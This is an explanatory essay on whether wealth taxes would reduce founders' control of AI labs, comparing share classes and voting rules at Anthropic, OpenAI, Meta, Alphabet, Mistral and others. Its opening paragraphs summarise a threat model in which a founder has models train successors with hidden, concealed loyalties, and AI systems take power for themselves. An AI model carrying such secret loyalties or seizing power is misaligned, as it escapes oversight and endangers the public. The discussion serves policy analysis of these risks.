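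Hidden loyalty is the route most relevant to founders. In a lab where AI does most of the research, only a handful of employees might know how the company trains each new model. A founder could instruct the current model to train its successor to serve the founder's interests and conceal this, and that successor could do the same to the next model. The company might then sell these models to armed forces that are rushing to automate because rival countries are doing so. The forces that ought to resist an order from the founder would already be running on the founder's systems when the order came.

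The plan could also fail, with worse results for everyone, if the AI systems turned out to have aims of their own and took power for themselves. A person who has replaced human soldiers and officials with AI has few people left who could restrain it.

Nobody has attempted anything like this, and Davidson and his co-authors were writing about AI more capable than any that existed in 2025. But one of their assumptions has become easier to believe. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported that AI was already writing all or almost all of the code for some of the company's engineers. He also pointed out that software engineers do much more than write code, but it is still easier to imagine a few people and their AI keeping a secret than hundreds of engineers doing so.

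A founder could attempt this without a majority of the votes, because the plan requires control over how the company trains and uses its models. An unscrupulous chief executive or a small group of senior engineers could have that control without owning many shares. Votes matter because they determine who could intervene. Directors who depend on the founder for their seats are less likely to insist on an inspection, and cannot easily dismiss the founder if they find something wrong.

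Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies set and enforce rules against misuse, including by their own leaders, and have their models audited for secret loyalties. Companies should also share their most capable systems with several independent parties, they argue, so that no small group has sole use of them. They want governments to supervise the leading labs more closely, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A lab could adopt all the measures for companies without any change in who owns its shares.

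Amodei shares some of these fears. In a podcast interview reported in February 2026, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In the essay he lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power, though he concedes that this was "somewhat awkward" for him to write. These companies run large data centres, know better than anyone how to use their models, and in some cases reach hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to manipulate. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of computing power unaccountably, or use their products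 for propaganda.

### Where the power would go

Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors that might set up an AI-powered autocracy, behind the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres, in that order. He ranks them lower because a company lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what it would need to do would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

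This ranking supports the most important reply to the argument against founder control, that any power taken from founders goes to somebody else. If founders pay their tax in shares, a state that already has an army and a police force also gains votes in the lab. The head of an AI company has an obvious interest in ranking governments as the greater danger, but Davidson and his co-authors, who have no such interest, also treat heads of government as possible plotters. By their reasoning, it is safest to keep the people who build the most capable AI separate from those who command soldiers, so a tax that gave a government control of a lab could make matters worse.

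If founders sell for cash instead, many of the shares may end up with large investment funds. Big fund managers hold stakes in most large listed companies, so the same few firms could gain the votes that founders lost at several labs. A fund manager doesn't direct research or give orders to a model, so this concentration is less alarming than a founder's. Labs might still compete less on safety if the same investors pressed them all to grow at the same pace.

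The reply is incomplete because power can shrink or spread when it changes hands. A founder's extra votes usually disappear in a sale, which gives each of the other shareholders a slightly larger say. If thousands of people hold the shares, none of them acquires the power the founder had. Critics of founder control also don't have to show that the new shareholders would be wiser than the founders. Those who care most about accountability can be content if someone can dismiss whoever runs the lab.

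Even so, investors would hold the power to dismiss a founder. They could remove one for recklessness, but also for refusing to release a profitable model. A company can be accountable to its shareholders but not to the people its products might harm. Critics who want accountability to the public therefore need a regulator, a court or an independent trustee as well as a change of shareholders.

### Whether a wealth tax would reduce founder control

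Even if founder control is dangerous, a wealth tax may not fix it. The tax is based on the value of shares, and companies can let founders keep their voting power even after losing almost all of their shares.

Some company charters give the founding family a fixed portion of the votes, regardless of how many shares it owns. The Ford family has kept 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company, even though its stake fell from 12% in 1956 to less than 2% in 2015. Bebchuk and Kastiel found a similar pattern at Comcast, where the founding family's stake fell from 45% in 1978 to less than 1%, while a rule adopted in 2001 guaranteed it a third of the votes. Anthropic's special founder share is a similar device.

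Under a charter like these, a wealth tax would reduce the founders' wealth but not their control. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, this would make them worse custodians of other people's investments, because they would bear less of the cost of their mistakes. The one-time 5% tax in California's Proposition 40 would have made little difference. Selling shares to pay it would have cut a founder's 10% stake to 9.5% and raised the threshold in the example above from $1 billion to about $1.05 billion. An annual 5% tax paid entirely by selling shares would halve the stake in about 14 years and double the threshold to $2 billion.

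Even when founders give up votes by selling shares, they may have to sell a large stake before losing their majority. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the charters of 122 American companies whose controllers had a secure hold. More than 80% of the charters would let the controller keep control with a stake below 10%. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went public, its two founders each owned about 18% and could have sold down to 1.4% each while keeping joint control.

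A wealth tax is most likely to take power from founders without a majority of the votes, but it could also weaken the legal checks on them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) criticises a Delaware law of that year for narrowing the definition of a controlling shareholder. The law generally excludes a founder with less than a third of the votes unless a contract lets the founder appoint a majority of the board. Delaware's courts scrutinise a company's dealings with its controlling shareholder more closely than its other business. A founder who sold shares to pay a tax and fell from 35% of the votes to 32% might therefore escape this extra scrutiny while running the company much as before.

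Some founders' power has little to do with shares. Sam Altman had taken no equity in OpenAI when the board dismissed him in 2023, and he returned because the employees and investors wanted him back. A wealth tax on his OpenAI shares would have raised no money and left his power unchanged.

A tax would be more effective against the power that money gives founders outside their companies, because it would reduce that power directly. Amodei fears that a few very rich people could come to control government policy, while ordinary citizens lose influence because the economy no longer needs their work. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American economic output in the Gilded Age, and that Musk, with roughly $700 billion, had already passed that level. Amodei thinks personal fortunes could run well into the trillions if AI succeeds as he expects. The $378 million campaign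 against Proposition 40 is a modest example of what such fortunes can buy. The control objection doesn't address this power, which is separate from control of a lab.

### Separate remedies for fortunes and votes

A person can accept much of both cases by holding that founders should have neither unlimited fortunes nor unchecked voting power. On this view, a tax should limit their fortunes, while changes to company law, company charters and AI regulation should constrain how they use their votes. The same person can therefore support a wealth tax and still want to protect the lab from a forced change of control.

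Amodei comes close to this position. He supports progressive taxation, either on everyone or aimed at AI companies, because he expects extreme inequality and few well-paid jobs. He warns other billionaires that if they don't support a good version of such a tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". He also lists "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the proposals that would not address the public's real concerns, which neither rules out nor endorses a well-designed one. He also wants the public to watch AI companies carefully and enforce limits on what they may do.

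Other AI leaders have proposed ways to share the wealth but have said less about voting control. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns in an April 2026 policy paper, where it warned of power and wealth becoming more concentrated. Altman favours giving everyone access to AI computing power, and Musk wants the federal government to send people generous cheques. People could receive all of these benefits without founders giving up any voting power.

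Bebchuk and Kastiel discuss several remedies for founders' voting control, including capping the number of votes per share, requiring more independent directors, and disclosing how much of their stake founders could sell without losing control. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma* argues that judges should scrutinize even ordinary business decisions more closely when a controller with a small stake can remove the directors who make them. Most of these proposals would protect investors, so a mission-driven lab that adopted them without also strengthening its public purpose might become more responsive to investors who want faster growth.

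Some limits on founders' extra votes would also cause problems when combined with a wealth tax. One common proposal ends a founder's extra votes once the founder's stake falls below a set level, such as 10%. Under an annual wealth tax, this rule would lead to the loss of control that the objection warns about, since founders who sold shares each year to pay the tax would move closer to that level. A rule that ended the extra votes on a fixed date, say ten years after the company listed its shares, would avoid this because the tax could not bring the date forward. But it would leave the founders in charge for those ten years, when the most dangerous decisions about AI may be made.

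Founders can also choose to separate wealth from control, and Anthropic's have partly done so. In his essay, Amodei wrote that the people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, far more than Proposition 40 would have taken. When Anthropic went public ten months later, they kept a narrow majority of the general shareholder votes.

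## Who holds the votes at the leading AI companies

The control objection assumes that a founder who sells shares to pay a wealth tax loses a proportionate amount of control. That depends on the company's charter, and the leading AI companies allocate votes differently.

In the simplest arrangement, every share carries one vote, so a founder with 8% of the shares casts 8% of the votes. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have super-voting shares, which give their founders more than one vote per share. Other charters, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, give a particular holder a set percentage of the votes, or the right to choose directors, regardless of how many ordinary shares that holder owns.

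| Company | Founders' economic stake | Founders' votes | Charter or body with a public mission | Would selling shares reduce founder control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly 1.4% each, 10% together | 50.1% of general votes, plus the votes on their ordinary shares | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects four of seven directors | No, as long as each founder keeps about 2% of their own holding |
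| OpenAI | Sam Altman: none as of October 2025 | No founder majority; a nonprofit foundation chooses the directors | Public benefit corporation under the foundation | No |
| Alphabet | About 12% (Page and Brin) | Just over half (2025) | None | Yes, if they sell ten-vote shares |
| Meta | About 13% (Mark Zuckerberg, 2025) | About 61% (2025) | None | Yes, but he starts well above half |
| SpaceX with xAI | About 42% (Elon Musk, before the merger) | About 79% (before the merger) | None | Yes, but he starts far above half |
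| Mistral | At least 8% for each of three founders (2025 estimate) | Depends on the company's statutes | None | Depends on the statutes |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private, need not publish | Private, need not publish | States a safety mission | Depends on the charter |
| Thinking Machines | Private, need not publish | Mira Murati reportedly controls both shareholder and board votes (2025) | Public benefit corporation | Partly |

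SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026 and later listed its shares, so its current percentages will differ from those in the table.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic described its structure in the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, a few weeks before it went public. Zinner, drawing on the final prospectus from November, reports the same 50.1% vote for the founders and the same division of board seats. The more detailed rules on how the founders use their vote come from accounts of the October filing.

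| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | The co-founders' company, the Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
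| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors; no general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The Class F share alone is enough to win the general vote, which covers shareholder resolutions and the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four through its Class T share, and the founders have no vote in that election. Together, the Founder LLC and the trust can choose the whole board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding their voting powers together as if they were percentages of one vote. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

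Outside investors had slightly more say before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the earlier board. Holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust already had the right to elect the other four. Under the new charter, the founders' 50.1% also lets them choose who fills the investors' old seat. The founders therefore gained voting power just as the company was selling tens of billions of dollars of stock to other people, which could not have happened if voting power were proportional to wealth.

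Selling more shares to the public won't erode the founders' majority either. Class F shares keep 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares the company issues, so new shares dilute only the 49.9% divided among the other shareholders.

Anthropic's largest corporate shareholders have no part in this contest. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, each more than the seven founders combined, but both hold Class N shares. The seven companies that bought stock privately alongside the public offering, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also received Class N shares. If these shares gain votes when a partner sells them, those votes also come out of the 49.9%.

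Suppliers have some leverage through contracts. Zinner describes agreements that determine when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release money, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company. A wealth tax on the founders wouldn't change these contracts.

### How the founders use the Class F share

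The Founder LLC has seven members: the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jack Clark. They decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them therefore control it. Dario Amodei needs the votes of three other members to get his way. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, contrasts this with SpaceX, whose stock market listing concentrated power in Musk alone.

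If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A shareholders back a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but six can, so a deadlock becomes more likely if one founder leaves or abstains. The Class A shareholders decide the outcome in a deadlock, so the founders' personal holdings of Class A stock would matter. Earlier sales of that stock to pay a tax could cause the founders to lose a general vote only in this situation.

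Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people often call him a co-founder, but he has no seat in the Founder LLC. He "will not participate in determining how our Class F common stock is voted", according to a footnote quoted in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). Any ordinary shares Mann owns carry one vote each, so two people of equal wealth can have very different amounts of power at Anthropic.

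Figures reported by Lichtenberg imply that Anthropic's seven founders each own roughly 1.4% of the company, or about 10% together. He reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that the 847 million shares Anthropic put into a charitable fund make up about 5% of the company. At the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, one founder's holding was worth about $21 billion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, stakes of this size would have given the founders only a limited voice after the public bought shares, had they not received special votes.

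Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder keeps a say over the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their shares. The remaining 2% of a founder's holding comes to about 4.8 million shares, worth some $430 million at the November 20 price, or 0.03% of Anthropic. If all seven went down to that minimum, they would together own about 0.2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general votes. The Comcast family had a less extreme arrangement, in which a stake of less than 1% came with a third of the votes.

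The low minimum fits the founders' pledge to donate 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with ten times the required shares. Lichtenberg writes about gifts rather than sales, but a rule based on how many shares a founder still has would presumably treat a sale to pay tax the same way.

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, each departure leaves the same 50.1% with fewer people. If the majority rule applies to whoever remains, two people could control the vote when only three founders are left. Dina reports that the founders may also name confidential, ranked successors. If successors count towards the minimum of three, the special vote could continue after all the founders are gone, and the public wouldn't know in advance who would inherit it.

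So a wealth tax would take the general vote from Anthropic's founders only if it pushed several of them below their minimum holdings, or if the Class F share itself were valued so highly that they gave it up. Merely making them sell ordinary shares would not be enough.

### Who controls the trust

The founders' majority still leaves them with only three board seats, so the trust matters a great deal. It has seats for five trustees, one of them vacant when Anthropic published the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, so shareholders have no vote on who serves, however much stock they buy.

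The trustees must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, one of the founders. This gives management time to object but no power to veto the appointment. A company listed on the Nasdaq would normally need independent directors in that committee role. KSL explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company" under the exchange's rules.

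Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None of the four made their name in AI safety, which supports his view, though trustees can still choose directors who know the subject.

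Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they cannot order the company to delay a model, but they can replace directors who refuse to insist on a delay. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust's directors could then try to stop the transfer.

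When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. This rule was not in the charter that loops examined in early October 2026. That charter allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several shareholder classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to override the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

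Mowshowitz found that the founders cannot overrule the trust with their 50.1% alone and also need the employees' votes. The employees' Class E shares may exist partly for this purpose, because they carry only votes on a few specified matters. They have no economic rights, so a founder's tax bill would not transfer them to anyone.

This makes employees important to the control objection in a way its supporters have not discussed. If the founders and trustees disagreed about releasing a dangerous model, the staff could decide whether the trust survived. Employees at a public company often have much of their wealth in its stock, so their financial interest in a release could be as strong as an outside investor's.

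Even if a hostile buyer obtained the Class T share, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But the law gives directors wide discretion over that purpose, so the charter protects the mission less than a board that believes in it would.

### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, still chooses the directors of OpenAI's business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and a warrant that could bring it more if the company's value grew enormously. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Later fundraising will have changed these percentages.

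The foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special right to appoint all of its directors and remove them at any time, so its control does not depend on its 26% stake. The foundation's own directors choose their successors, as at many charities, so no shareholder can vote them out. The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorney general of Delaware, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

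The two boards have largely the same members, and Sam Altman sits on both. This makes the foundation less independent in practice than its legal powers suggest, but the overlap does not come from share ownership.

Altman received no OpenAI shares in the restructuring, so a wealth tax could make him sell only his other investments. Other founders and early employees own OpenAI stock and might have to sell some of it to pay the tax. The buyers would own part of the company's value but would not gain the right to choose its directors. The foundation would normally owe nothing, because the taxes under discussion apply to individuals.

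OpenAI was considering a stock market listing by late 2025. A listing would help employees raise cash for a tax bill. It would not by itself end the foundation's right to appoint directors, although investors could press for a weaker foundation as a condition of buying shares. Elon Musk challenged the company's conversion in court, and a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

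According to Fortune, only three for-profit companies have ever appointed people to guard their mission who could override investors: Anthropic, OpenAI, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Super-voting shares at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The more familiar way to protect founders is to give their shares extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Founders at these companies need to hold enough super-voting shares to keep a majority of the votes.

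Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority of the votes alone, but together they do. Alphabet can pay employees or buy other companies with Class C shares, which carry no votes, without reducing the founders' share of the vote. Class B shares generally become one-vote Class A shares when the founders transfer them, so sales could eventually end the pair's small majority.

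Demis Hassabis, not Page or Brin, runs Alphabet's AI lab, Google DeepMind. He sold DeepMind, which he co-founded, to Google in 2014. If safety at Google depends on Hassabis, it already depends on somebody without a controlling vote. Supporters of the objection would have to show that Page and Brin give him more freedom to be careful than other shareholders would.

Mark Zuckerberg has a much larger voting margin at Meta, where about 13% of the shares gave him about 61% of the votes in 2025. Musk had an even larger margin at SpaceX before it merged with xAI. Both could sell a lot of stock before other shareholders could outvote them.

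None of the three companies is a mission-driven lab. xAI came close, because it started as a public benefit corporation, but it had given up that status by May 2024. It could do so partly because no independent body could block the change. Anthropic's founders couldn't make the same change with their 50.1% alone. Delaware law requires the board to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board.

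### Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

The objection seems to apply best to younger private companies, since their founders are often short of cash and their shares are hard to sell. These companies' voting rules are also harder for outsiders to see.

Estimates in September 2025 gave each of Mistral's three founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, at least 8% of the company. New investors have bought in since then. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French form of company whose statutes can distribute votes almost however the shareholders like. If each share carries one vote, three stakes of about that size add up to well under half the votes, so the founders have some influence but no majority. If the statutes give them extra votes, the effect of a sale depends on what happens to those votes when the shares change hands. Whether the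 founders could lose control of Mistral, as some French opponents of the Zucman tax suggested, therefore depends on what the statutes say about votes.

Safe Superintelligence is closer to what the objection describes. Ilya Sutskever, who warned Musk about absolute control in a 2017 email, co-founded it in 2024 to build safe AI far more capable than people. The company has promised to pursue no other goal or product until it succeeds. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product to sell, so a founder could owe a large wealth tax and have little cash to pay it.

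If Sutskever's shares carry one vote each, he would lose votes by selling them, and the buyers could be people who want a product sooner. A special founder share would prevent that. His company counts as a mission-driven lab only if its charter or a governing body holds it to its mission. A public statement of the mission isn't enough, because it isn't binding the way a charter is.

Thinking Machines combines fixed and multiplied votes. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 as a public benefit corporation. According to reports that year, the founding team's shares carry 100 votes each, and the other founders agreed to let Murati vote theirs. She also has a board vote that outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If she sold some of her shares, she would lose shareholder votes but keep her board vote, unless the other shareholders gained the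 power to change the rules behind it. She could also lose votes if the other founders had to sell their 100-vote shares to pay their own tax.

### Which companies fit the objection

A wealth tax could end founder control only if the founders hold a majority of the votes now and that majority depends on the shares they would sell. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX meet both conditions, although the founders of Meta and SpaceX are far from losing their majorities. None of the three companies has a binding public mission for a new owner to abandon, so anyone raising the objection on their behalf would have to argue that a particular founder, such as Zuckerberg or Musk, is more careful with AI than the shareholders who would replace him.

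The version of the objection in which rivals or foreign states buy control is strongest when each share carries one vote, because the buyer then gets every vote the founder gives up. Super-voting shares usually lose most of their votes when sold, which would help a rival only if it already owned many ordinary shares. Google, the rival with the largest stake in Anthropic, has no general vote there.

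The weaker claim about lost influence can hold even if founders don't have a majority of the votes. It could apply to Mistral's founders, or to any early employee whose ordinary shares let them vote at shareholder meetings. At Anthropic it applies mainly to the seven founders' Class A shares, which matter when the founders are deadlocked.

The safety argument applies only to companies that are both mission-driven and vulnerable to a founder's sale of shares. Anthropic and OpenAI are clearly mission-driven, but their charters keep control largely separate from their founders' fortunes. Thinking Machines is partly exposed, and Safe Superintelligence may be, depending on its charter. A tax that exempted the founders of every AI company to protect these two would also exempt Musk, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin.

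## How many votes a founder would lose by selling shares to pay the tax

Simple algebra shows roughly how long Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, or Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, could sell shares to pay a wealth tax before losing their voting majorities.

### From a tax bill to lost votes

Suppose a founder owes wealth tax at a rate *t* on the value of their shares and pays it by selling some of them. Founders usually got their shares for almost nothing, so nearly the whole sale price is a capital gain. If the government taxes that gain at a rate *g*, the founder keeps 1 − *g* of every dollar. The fraction of the holding the founder must sell each year is therefore

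*s* = *t* / (1 − *g*).

Very rich Californians pay 37.1% on long-term gains, 23.8% to the federal government and 13.3% to the state. Walczak adds tax at this rate when he estimates what founders would owe in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent*. At that rate, a founder must sell about 3.2% of the holding to pay a 2% wealth tax and 7.9% to pay a 5% one. A founder who sells a fraction *s* of the holding each year still has (1 − *s*)ⁿ of the original shares after *n* annual payments.

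The number of shares a founder must sell to pay the tax doesn't depend on the share price, provided that the founder sells at the price the tax authority used. If the shares double in value, the founder owes twice as much, but each share also sells for twice as much.

To get from shares to votes, let *f* be the founder's fraction of the company and *k* the number of votes on each founder share. Everyone else has one vote per share, and a founder share also drops to one vote when the founder sells it. The founder's fraction of the votes is

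*k* × *f* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *f*).

The founder has a majority when *k* × *f* is larger than 1 − *f*, which means *f* must be above 1 / (*k* + 1). That threshold is half the company with one vote per share, one eleventh (about 9.1%) with ten votes, and about 1% with the 100-vote shares reported at Thinking Machines.

These formulas assume that one person owns all the super-voting shares and has no other money to pay the tax with. They also assume that the company pays no dividends, has no non-voting shares, and does not issue or buy back shares.

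### Zuckerberg's majority at Meta

Zuckerberg fits these assumptions fairly well. He owns nearly all of Meta's ten-vote shares, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* by PRI, an investor network that wants Meta to publish voting results separately for each share class. Walczak put Zuckerberg's stake at 13.6% and his votes at 61.0% in January 2026, and the formula also gives 61%. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that by October he had 13.4% of the company and 60.6% of the votes. The formula gives 60.7%.

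He would have to sell about a third of his shares to fall below 9.1%. Starting from 13.6%, his votes would change as follows.

| Annual wealth tax | Tax on gains from sales | Holding sold each year | Votes after five payments | Payment that ends his majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 2% | 58% | 20th |
| 2% | 37.1% | 3.2% | 57% | 13th |
| 5% | None | 5% | 54% | 8th |
| 5% | 37.1% | 7.9% | Just under 50% | 5th |

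A one-time 5% tax such as Proposition 40 would have left him with just under 60% of the votes, or about 59% if he also paid tax on the sale. The annual 5% tax that Sanders and Khanna propose would threaten his majority far more. Under Warren's 3% rate on fortunes above $1 billion, he would lose his majority at about the ninth payment if he also paid 37.1% tax on his gains.

Meta estimated a larger loss. Selling enough stock to pay California's tax could have cut Zuckerberg's share of the votes to about 53%, according to a company filing cited in *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026). By the formula, he would have to sell about a quarter of his shares to fall that far.

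An ordinary 5% bill would require selling far fewer shares. Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) lists 315.8 million ten-vote shares, carrying 56.1% of the votes, in the companies through which Zuckerberg holds most of his stock. At the same ratio, his total of 60.6% of the votes corresponds to about 341 million shares, worth about $198 billion at $580.60 each, the starting price in an agreement he signed with Meta in October. *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) puts his potential tax bill at $12 billion. To pay it, he would have to sell about $19 billion of stock, a little under 10% of his holding, and he would keep about 58% of the votes.

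The 53% estimate may assume a much larger tax bill, because one clause in Proposition 40 could have taxed founders on their votes rather than their shares. It may also include other sales or new shares. Either way, he would have kept his majority. The committee of independent directors that negotiated with him also found that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control", but it counted the wealth tax among the main reasons this could change.

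Page and Brin could sell much less of their stake before losing control. Walczak puts their combined holdings at 11.3% of Alphabet and 52.3% of the votes. The formula would give 56%, but Alphabet has non-voting shares, and other people own some of its ten-vote shares. Page and Brin would lose their joint majority after selling about 8% of their ten-vote shares, roughly what one year of a 5% tax could require. They could delay this by selling non-voting shares first.

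### Founders at Mistral and Anthropic

Each Mistral founder's 8% stake was worth about €940 million in September 2025, based on the valuation in Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025). A 2% tax would have cost each of them about €19 million a year. *The Zucman Tax*, a note from the French think tank BSI Economics, concludes that they most likely could not pay it.

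If Mistral's shares carry one vote each, a founder with 8% who sold shares to pay the tax would have about 6.5% of the votes after ten years. The three together would fall from 24% to just under 20%, losing influence rather than control. French tax on the sales probably wouldn't make this worse, because Zucman's proposal sets a minimum for a person's total taxes, so capital gains tax on the sales would count towards the 2%. The founders would lose about as many votes if they handed shares to the state instead of selling them.

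Anthropic's co-founders are far better protected. Based on figures Lichtenberg reports, each would still own ten times the minimum needed for a say over the Class F share after giving away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged. A co-founder who then sold 5% of the remaining shares each year would reach the minimum after about 45 years, or about 28 years if the government also taxed the gains on those sales at 37.1%. The gift would reduce each holding by as much as 31 years of a 5% tax.

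### The cost of raising money

Issuing new shares reduces a founder's fraction of the company just as selling shares does, so the same formula applies to both. If a funding round leaves existing shareholders with 90% of the company, a founder loses about as many votes as in five years of selling shares to pay a 2% tax. If the founder must also pay 37.1% on the gains from those sales, the same loss takes a little over three years.

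*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold 3% of its shares for $29 billion in May 2026. The sale diluted existing holders about as much as a year and a half of a 2% annual wealth tax would.

Mistral's founders have had to give up much more to raise money. The company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. If that valuation included the new money, and all of it paid for new shares, the new investors got 14.5% of the company. Earlier shareholders' stakes then shrank as much as they would in almost eight years of selling shares to pay a 2% tax. The €3 billion round that Samsung led a year later, at a valuation of about €21 billion, would have had a similar effect. On these assumptions, the founders lost about as large a fraction of their votes in twelve months as they would have lost in 15 years of a 2% tax.

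However, founders can refuse a funding round but not a tax. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, reports that Meta's managers presented forecasts in May 2026 showing that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, beginning as early as that autumn. Zuckerberg told the committee of independent directors that he would not support a large sale of stock that reduced his voting power. The founders of a young company that is running out of money have much less choice.

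Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by issuing stock before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. The formula gives nearly the same amount. To reduce his stake from 13.4% to 9.1%, Meta would have to issue about 47% more shares, and at $580.60 each, the new shares would sell for about $700 billion.

A company can also offset a founder's sales by buying back its own stock from other shareholders. If it retires 2% of its shares each year, a founder who sells 2% of their holding each year keeps the same fraction of the company. Gerut explains that buybacks helped raise Zuckerberg's share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. In 2025 Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks, or about 1.8% of its value at $580.60 a share. That rate would nearly offset the sales needed to pay a 2% wealth tax if he owed no tax on his gains. But by October 2026 Meta had bought back no stock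 for four straight quarters because it wanted the cash for AI, and it was still paying employees in shares.

### Selling non-voting shares first

In January 2027, Meta will give every shareholder one new nonvoting Class C share for each share they own. Half of Zuckerberg's economic stake will then be in shares he could sell to pay a wealth tax without losing any votes.

The directors first suggested a narrower plan in August 2026, a dividend of non-voting stock that Meta would pay only if Proposition 40 became law and Zuckerberg owed the tax. Gioino reports that Zuckerberg did not want to repeat long negotiations if other governments proposed similar taxes. The final agreement does not depend on the tax, so the measure's defeat in November didn't cancel it. In return, Zuckerberg promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads the company.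 His holding companies had enough votes to approve the new charter without a shareholder meeting.

According to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), Zuckerberg can immediately sell 20% of his new shares, which is 10% of his whole stake. The agreement "staples" the rest to his voting shares, so for each stapled share he sells, he must generally also sell a voting share or convert a ten-vote share into a one-vote share. Every quarter, Meta will release another 2.5% of the new shares from this condition, as long as he still works full-time as an executive or executive chair.

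The first batch, 10% of his stake, would have been just large enough to cover the Proposition 40 tax. At $580.60 a share, it is worth about $20 billion, and he would have needed to sell about $19 billion of shares to pay a $12 billion bill.

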